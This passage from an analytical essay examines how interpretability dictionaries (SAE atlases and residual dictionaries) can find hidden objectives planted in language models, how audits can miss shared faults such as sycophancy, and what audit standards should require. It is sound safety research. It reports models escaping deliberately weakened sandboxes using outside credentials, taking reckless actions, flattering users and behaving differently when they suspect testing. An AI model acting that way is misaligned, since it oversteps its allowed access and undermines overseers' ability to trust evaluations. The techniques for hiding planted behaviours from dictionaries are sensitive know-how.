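For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on each altered Mistral model. They also trained a *pairwise crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained jointly on two models, here the altered Mistral and Llama. They did not train these baselines for Qwen.

| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the planted objective |
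|---|---|---|
| SAE for that model alone | 400 million tokens | 12 |
| Pairwise crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, 360 transcripts for the residual | 1 |

The planted objective ranked first in all six runs of the atlas method, three for each model. For the dessert brand, the best latent's top examples included the words "Consider Lunaria Mousse". Pushing the model away from the six highest-ranked directions while it wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. The behaviour was absent on the control prompts both before and after the edit, so this doesn't show that the edit left the model's other abilities intact. Wu and Che warn that such edits can make answers generic.

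The comparison with the baselines favours the atlas method for reasons unrelated to the atlas. In the Mistral dessert audit, 9,991 of the residual dictionary's 17,056 training tokens (59%) came from transcripts that showed the objective. The baselines' 400 million tokens must have been mostly other text, unless Wu and Che repeated a few hundred transcripts thousands of times. A latent for the dessert brand would therefore have reduced the loss much more often in the residual dictionary than in the baselines. The baseline SAE also had only 4,096 latents to represent the whole activation, while the atlas method had 65,536 for common features and 4,096 for the rest.

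Wu and Che attribute the better rank to the subtraction, which removes common words and chat formatting that would otherwise take up latents. This explanation is plausible, and they could test it by training an ordinary SAE on the raw activations from the same transcripts. If that SAE also ranked the objective first, the atlas would have added little.

The auditor in this test also knew which prompts to examine. The model's objective appeared in every audit transcript, so anyone who read a few of them would have noticed the dessert brand. This is good evidence that the residual can isolate a mechanism once someone has suspicious transcripts, but it doesn't show that the method finds a goal that no prompt has yet elicited.

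LoRA objectives may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models before and after narrow training. The average change in activations on the first few tokens of random web text was enough to reveal the training topic. A language model given this evidence identified the broad objective more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, so planting objectives that way would be a harder test for the atlas method.

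### Why Qwen leaves a large residual

Wu and Che also measured how well the atlas fits each model by replacing the model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. They report the change as KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. Mistral's was 0.43 when it was outside the panel, about the same as OLMo 2's inside it. Qwen's was about 1.25 outside the panel and 0.18 inside.

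An atlas of the same size and design reconstructed Qwen well (0.18) once Qwen was in the panel, so this kind of dictionary can represent Qwen. The gap between the two fits therefore measures the panel's coverage. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo do not predict Qwen's activations well.

But the residual is not a list of things that only Qwen has. The atlas left 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen was outside the panel, and 53% even when it was inside. For Mistral, the figures were 59% and 35%. More than half of each model's residual could therefore be things that the atlas would miss even with that model in the panel, including features common to all five models. Wu and Che use "panel-uncovered" and "panel-unreconstructed" interchangeably, but only the second describes the residual accurately. Running the same residual audit on a panel model would show how large a residual to expect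 from an ordinary model.

Moving Qwen out of the panel also stops the encoder from reading Qwen's activations. If Qwen and the panel both represent a feature but do so on different tokens, part of it will end up in the residual. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, provide evidence on how much this matters. They trained a shared dictionary on models of about a billion parameters, froze it, and attached new models in two ways. The figures are shares of the variance explained by an SAE trained for the new model alone:

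| New model | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.795 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.881 | 0.972 |

Adding an encoder reduced the variance that the decoder alone left unexplained by roughly 45% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. The existing latents could therefore explain much of the residual. The effect may be smaller in Wu and Che's atlas because they combine latent values from all four panel models, while Ognev and colleagues decoded from one model's values at a time.

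Wu and Che also examined the residual's content on political topics, this time without planting anything. They trained residual dictionaries on ordinary web text and compared transcripts about politics with neutral ones. Qwen's residual latents responded to text that justified emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Turning these latents down reduced the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% and had essentially no effect on 100 prompts about unrelated subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

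This is good evidence that the latents influence Qwen's answers, but it doesn't show that the framing is unusual. Mistral's residual had a political cluster too, about denying protest permits and justifying surveillance. Wu and Che acknowledge that a panel with models closer to Qwen might absorb the framing and remove it from the residual.

A different method gives the finding some support. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with Qwen 3 using a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model. One latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely Qwen's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They caution that such a latent shows a difference in representation, and that Llama may still have the same concept in another form.

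### Faults that the whole panel shares

Wu and Che concede that a mechanism found in every panel model counts as normal and doesn't appear as uncovered. For example, suppose that all four panel models and the new one tend to agree with users who are wrong. On a particular token, the new model's activation is

$$h_\star = 2e + 3s + 1.5b$$

where $e$ represents the user's error, $s$ represents agreeing anyway, and $b$ promotes a dessert brand. The three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The panel models represent the first two features, so the atlas has latents for them, and the fitted decoder rebuilds $2e + 3s$. The residual is $1.5b$. An auditor who looked only there would find the dessert brand, the weakest of the three, and no sign of the flattery.

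The residual would stay the same even if the new model flattered users twice as strongly as the panel does, because fitting the decoder would double the length of one column. The latent's support would rise by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so an auditor who compared support across models might notice. If the new model flattered users as much as the others do, that comparison would show nothing unusual. The auditor would have to read the latent's label, recognise the behaviour as a fault, and report it even though every model has it.

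One panel model with the fault may be enough to hide it, because the atlas can lower its loss by learning a feature that only one model has. Auditors who enlarge the panel will find fewer ordinary features in the residual, but they will also miss more faults.

The studies of language models as judges suggested that shared faults are common, and studies of other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four models tested got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. This is only indirect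 evidence about what an atlas would absorb, because two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. But it is a reason not to assume that models from five developers have separate sets of faults.

### Features rebuilt under the wrong latent

The residual depends on the total reconstruction $D_\star z_A$, not on how the latents divide it. In the tax-law example, the dictionary with absorption rebuilds $g + s$ perfectly through its tax-law latent while its general law latent stays inactive. The residual is zero, so a second dictionary has nothing to learn from and can't correct the false negative. A wrong label on an atlas latent also leaves the residual unchanged.

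Attaching a new model can create errors of this kind. Suppose the new model adds $1.5b$, where $b$ is the brand direction, whenever a text mentions desserts, and the atlas has a dessert latent with a value of 1 on those tokens. If the attachment text mentions desserts often enough, the best-fitting column for that latent is the ordinary dessert direction plus $1.5b$. The hidden objective then becomes part of the latent labelled "desserts", and the residual contains no trace of it. The only clue is that the column is 1.8 times as long as it would otherwise be.

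Wu and Che fit the decoder with ridge regression, which penalises long columns, and this affects how much reaches the residual. In the simplest case, a latent with value 1 on $n$ tokens gets the fraction

$$\frac{n}{n + \lambda}$$

of its best-fitting column. Wu and Che's choice for Mistral was $\lambda = 1000$. A dessert latent active on 200 tokens would get only a sixth of its column, leaving most of the brand feature in the residual, where the auditor could find it. But five sixths of the ordinary dessert feature would also be there and would look like something outside the panel.

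This could affect many latents, because Wu and Che fitted columns for 65,536 latents using only 52,622 tokens. Any latent that was never active on those tokens gets no column. One of the top examples in the dessert audit was "signature mousse cakes", which might reflect an ordinary dessert feature as well as the planted one. Control transcripts about real dessert brands would help separate the two.

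The residual can also reflect features that the new model lacks. Suppose the panel represents sarcasm on a token but the new model, which usually does too, does not. The decoder still predicts the sarcasm direction, and subtracting the prediction leaves that direction with a minus sign. A residual latent could learn this pattern, and its strongest examples would all be sarcastic texts. An auditor would probably label it "sarcasm" and conclude that the new model represents sarcasm more strongly than the panel, when it actually represents it less strongly on those texts. Auditors can catch this error by checking whether a residual direction is nearly opposite to a column of $D_\star$.

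Giving the new model an encoder would reduce these prediction errors, but it could also put new features under old labels. Ognev and colleagues attached Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model, to a dictionary trained on base models. The dictionary explained slightly more of the chat model's variance than an SAE trained for that model alone, so latents labelled for base models largely captured anything that chat training added. The latents' values still correlated well with those in the base models (median 0.79), and typically 31 of a latent's 50 strongest examples were the same. So most labels probably still apply, but auditors should check the ones they rely on.

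### What the second dictionary reintroduces

The residual dictionary is another SAE, so absorption and gaps in the training text can affect it too. In the dictionaries trained on ordinary web text, only 2,939 of Mistral's 8,192 latents and 6,723 of Qwen's were ever active. Wu and Che trained the Mistral dictionary on 870,000 token positions, repeated six times, and the Qwen dictionary on two million, so a feature found on one token in a million would barely have appeared.

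Some of the residual may not be missing features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error of ordinary SAEs into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. The second, nonlinear part probably isn't made of features that a larger SAE would learn. In one SAE, the reconstruction predicted half of this nonlinear error. If atlas residuals behave similarly, some residual latents will represent the atlas's mistakes instead of the new model's features.

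Small samples can also make a latent look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues classified 1,397 latents in their shared dictionary as specific to one model, based on 20,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of them still qualified. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that joint training favours shared features, so a residual dictionary might contain more latents that are truly specific to one model. Auditors should still test a residual latent on fresh text, and on the panel models, before calling it unique to the new model.

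The choice of seed also matters here. Two auditors who share an atlas but each train a residual dictionary may get different latents, which is the disagreement that a reference dictionary was supposed to remove. Wu and Che's planted objectives ranked first with all three seeds, so prominent features may reliably appear across seeds. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results suggest that narrower features are less stable. Their broad Communist Party latent appeared with all three seeds, but a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and Qwen latents for narrower political claims appeared with only two. Some of these narrower latents also disappeared when fewer latents were reserved for each model.

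Auditors could avoid this disagreement by publishing one residual dictionary for each new model and all using it, but they would then share its omissions as well as the atlas's.

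## Should an audit standard name one dictionary, require several, or name none?

An audit standard sets out what auditors must do and report before a regulator or customer relies on their verdict. It could name one dictionary that every auditor must use, require several in each audit, or name none and judge auditors by how well they find deliberately planted properties.

### The case for naming one

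People can contest a verdict more easily if they can rerun the analysis that produced it. A developer who disputes a finding can check the latent behind it if the dictionary is public, but has to take the auditor's word for it if the dictionary is private.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that used different methods to examine how a network carries out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and reached contradictory conclusions. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

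A free choice of dictionary also lets an auditor shop for a result. In the earlier worked example, each dictionary had a 0.20 chance of hiding a real property. An auditor who wanted to please the developer could try five dictionaries and report only one that showed nothing. If their gaps were independent, the chance that at least one hid the property would be

$$1 - 0.80^5 \approx 0.67$$

If 0.15 of the 0.20 came from a common cause, the chance would still be 37%. With a named dictionary, it stays at 20%.

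A named dictionary's defects are also easier to document. If someone shows that its latent for law misses tax law, every auditor can add tax prompts or use another method for that topic. Wu and Che come closest to supporting a named dictionary. They argue that audits rely on stable views of the evidence, and that no current tool lets auditors compare different models on equal terms. But they only propose an instrument and don't argue that a standard should require it.

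A fixed public instrument can also become a target for optimisation, because a developer can adjust a model until the instrument shows nothing wrong.

### The case for requiring several

If every audit uses the same dictionary and that dictionary lacks a feature for a hidden property, every model with the property can pass, and no audit will produce a conflicting result to reveal the mistake. With several dictionaries, some audits would catch the property, and the disagreement would give people a reason to investigate the audits that missed it.

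*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about models used as evaluators. It warns that the evaluators for this system card (the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety) came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

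A rule that requires several dictionaries has to define what counts as a different one. Dictionaries with a common origin can miss the same features, and retraining with a new random seed mostly guards against misses that happen by chance. The standard would do better to require tools that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as an SAE trained on other text or a probe on the raw activations.

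It also has to say what happens when the instruments disagree. The table gives the share of real cases that auditors could see with two dictionaries, using the same 0.20 assumption and ignoring the auditors' own slips:

| Rule | Independent gaps | Mostly common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up a sign in either dictionary | 96% | 85% |
| Report a sign only if both show it | 64% | 75% |

One dictionary alone would show 80%, so requiring both to agree would make audits worse at finding hidden properties. Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether several SAE training runs consistently recover a feature. That is a sensible way to test a claim that a latent represents something real, but a standard should not let auditors dismiss a suspicious latent for failing this check before anyone has tested the model.

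### The case for naming none yet

Any dictionary named today might soon look like a poor choice. Google has already lowered its default L0, newer training methods have reduced absorption, and probes on raw activations did better than latents on many tasks. If an auditor can find hidden goals by another method, a standard probably shouldn't force them to use an SAE.

Lan and colleagues name no dictionary. They want researchers to share replications, criticisms and negative results on a common online platform, then turn the practices that work into guidelines open to revision. They suggest, for example, that a method should recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before anyone uses it on a model whose workings are unknown. For SAEs, they would also check recall, the share of relevant cases in which a latent is active, because absorption can lower it.

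They discuss the objection that it is too early for standards of any kind. They answer that researchers should start drafting standards now, but that nobody should adopt or trust the drafts before testing them in practice. So they favour rules that leave the method open.

They also use a hypothetical audit to show why a standard should require more than reproducibility. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. Their method was activation patching, which involves copying part of the model's activity from one run into another to see what changes. The auditors fix the model version and data, repeat the main experiments with new seeds, and get similar results.

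Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". That probability can rise because a third answer has become less likely, even if the model favours "urgent" over "non-urgent" no more than before. The auditors recalculate the effect using the difference between the model's raw scores for the two labels:

$$\Delta \ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent})$$

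Several supposedly important parts now have almost no effect, or a negative one. The study's main claim fails even though its results were reproducible.

A standard based on performance would need a pass mark, and checking a strict one would require many test models. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten planted behaviours, a team of auditors could miss the behaviour in at most one of AuditBench's 56 test models. The tests would also need behaviours that the team had not already seen.

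For now, it seems best for a standard to name no dictionary but to adopt two conditions from the other positions. Auditors should declare their dictionary and its version before they see any results, which would prevent most cases of choosing a dictionary for the results it gives and let others rerun the analysis. They should also use at least one check that does not depend on that dictionary. The standard could still encourage a common dictionary for comparison, but it should not allow a model to pass an audit on that dictionary's results alone.

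### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a disclosure rule that would apply whichever dictionary auditors used. Suppose an auditor turns down a latent labelled "concealment" and the model starts to disclose a secret. The edit had an effect, but the auditor needs further assumptions about the dictionary and the edit to conclude that the model normally conceals the secret through that latent. Lin and Liu call these *identification assumptions* and want every paper that makes a causal claim to state them, as economists are expected to do.

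They list four for SAEs. Studies discussed in earlier sections give reasons to doubt each one:

| Assumption | What it means | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Basis recoverability | The SAE finds the model's own directions | Two SAEs that differed only in seed shared as few as 30% of their latents |
| Atomicity | No latent is a combination of simpler ones | Meta-SAEs divided the Einstein latent into several parts |
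| Monosemanticity | Each latent represents one concept | A latent for words about time also responded weakly to political words |
| Completeness | The SAE captures every feature that affects the behaviour | Wider GPT-2 dictionaries recovered information that narrower ones had missed |

Completeness matters most for a verdict of "absent", because one missing latent can make that verdict wrong. But Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language, and "we found no evidence of a hidden goal" isn't causal language. An audit standard based on their rule would have to extend it to negative findings.

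The rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an important assumption failed.

Two people independently coded 30 interpretability papers for *validation substitution*, which means treating a good test score or a successful edit as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect them. Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements in two ways. Under the strict rule, which chose the answer with less substitution, 19 of the 30 papers did it. Under the permissive rule, 26 did. All six SAE papers did it even under the strict rule, compared with two of seven on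 activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known failures of activation patching have made researchers in that area more careful. If so, publishing a reference dictionary's known faults might have a similar effect, though these numbers are small.

The coders' agreement varied by question:

| Question about each paper | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
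| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove the claim wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute validation for identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu argue that the low figure for disclosure helps their case, because clear statements would have been easier to code. That may be right, but a vague coding rule would also produce a low figure. Another person recoded the papers, and Lin and Liu compared the new answers with the strict ones. Kappa was only 0.08 for disclosure and 0.25 for substitution.

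Neither coder found a section devoted to identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. But both had read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section, so both could have missed the same ones. A smaller audit provides better evidence, because one person searched the main text of ten papers and found no such section in any of them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so neither audit can show how common the omission is across the field. Whatever the true rate is, an auditor can hardly defend a verdict without saying what it depends on.

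### Cost, updates and ownership

If a standard required several dictionary suites the size of Gemma Scope, only a few large organisations would have the compute to conduct audits. An audit that reads one layer needs much less compute, and many probes need little. A standard could therefore require a different kind of check, such as a probe, before requiring a second full suite.

Someone also has to maintain the dictionary. Correcting a label is simple if each version is numbered and old versions stay available. Retraining the dictionary, for example to include another model, is more disruptive because the latents change and auditors can no longer match old ones to new ones by number. Wu and Che want auditors to reuse one set of latents across models, but even they never compare latent numbers between their two atlases. Running the old and new versions on the same models for a while would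 show which verdicts the change affects.

Lan and colleagues propose a tool that would record which claims depend on which assumptions and alert people when an assumption proved false. If audits recorded the latents behind their verdicts, such a tool could list the audits to recheck when a law latent was found to be faulty.

Model updates are a separate problem because new versions can arrive faster than people can study a dictionary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released Mythos 5.2 by November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of these models in more than 1,800 scenarios. Each scenario placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping.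 Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. When behavior changes this much between versions, people can learn little about the next version from an audit of the current one. A standard should therefore specify which updates require a new audit and whether the auditor must first check that the old dictionary still works.

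For a closed model, the developer may own the only suitable dictionary. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods, says the company studied Claude Mythos Preview with an SAE trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE came from a snapshot saved late in training, and its latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An outside auditor who can only send prompts can't use this dictionary or train another, because both require the model's activations.

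Naming a public dictionary would not help in this case, and accepting the developer's dictionary would let the company under audit supply the tool used to audit it. As a partial solution, the developer could run the auditor's texts through the SAE and return the active latents, including for texts on known topics to test whether the latents respond. It could also let the auditor train probes inside its secure systems. Both options depend on the developer's cooperation, so auditors should report exactly what access they had.

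### What laws and system cards ask for

Lan and colleagues describe current rules as requiring certain outcomes without specifying an interpretability method. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately, though Lan and colleagues note that the required level is unclear. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2023 that lenders who refuse credit because of someone's spending must identify the specific behaviour responsible. Draft Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices emphasises clear interpretation but acknowledges that the predictions of authorised devices are often hard to explain. On this account, none of these rules requires a particular dictionary.

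Developers have begun to include interpretability evidence in their system cards. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had "experimented with" SAE features and other interpretability methods while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It then used interpretability to make a much stronger claim, saying its analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. To check this, an outsider would need to know which internal signals the claim relied on and how Anthropic had tested what they meant.

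Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places "White-box analyses of model internals" in a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment. It says Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The card also names a separate company framework for meeting Anthropic's obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes that framework as a set of protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

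Evidence from inside a model may become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also draws on interpretability, internal transcripts, monitoring during training and outside testing. If developers rely more on internal evidence, readers will have more need to know which tool produced it.

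### Rewriting a bare verdict

An audit report might say only this:

> Five auditors found no evidence that the model conceals information from users.

A reader could easily take this for five independent results. Here is a fuller statement of the same verdict, with invented details:

> Five auditors examined Model M, snapshot 7, for signs that it conceals information from users, and found none. All five read layer 24 through the same dictionary, RD-24 version 1.3, and used its published labels, so their verdicts count as evidence from one instrument. The dictionary has 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 50, and its developers trained it on ordinary web text and an earlier snapshot of the model. Its "withholding information" latent does not respond to French text, and nobody has tested that latent on conversations longer than 2,000 tokens. The dictionary left 27% of the variance unexplained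 on the audit transcripts, compared with 18% on ordinary web text, and no auditor examined what it left out. In an earlier trial on 40 models with planted secrets, these five auditors, using this dictionary, all missed the same six. A separate tester ran 400 prompts without using the dictionary and found no concealment. A probe on the raw activations also found none, but it read the same layer and is only partly independent of the dictionary. The audit therefore has two independent instruments, the dictionary and the behavioural tests. If the dictionary has no working latent for this kind of concealment, the five verdicts add nothing, and the conclusion depends on the probe and the behavioural tests. The result does not cover later snapshots.

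Readers can use the trial figure to estimate how strong the evidence from the five verdicts is. Six joint misses in 40 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%. If one model in ten conceals information and there are no false alarms, the chance that this model conceals information after five verdicts of "absent" is 1.6%, with a range of 0.6% to 3.2% across the interval. The residual figures also call for caution, because the dictionary fitted the audit transcripts less well than ordinary text.

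Auditors could still fill in a statement like this carelessly. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections can become boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from box-ticking. Automating the review would not solve this by itself. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to compare a written explanation with a checklist. In their example, the explanation passed eight of ten checks, failing those on different seeds and on alternative choices made while simplifying the mechanism. The tool checks the text for evidence, so a false claim with convincing evidence written beside it could pass. A standard should therefore require auditors to keep their prompts, settings and dictionary file, so someone else can rerun part of the audit and check the figures.
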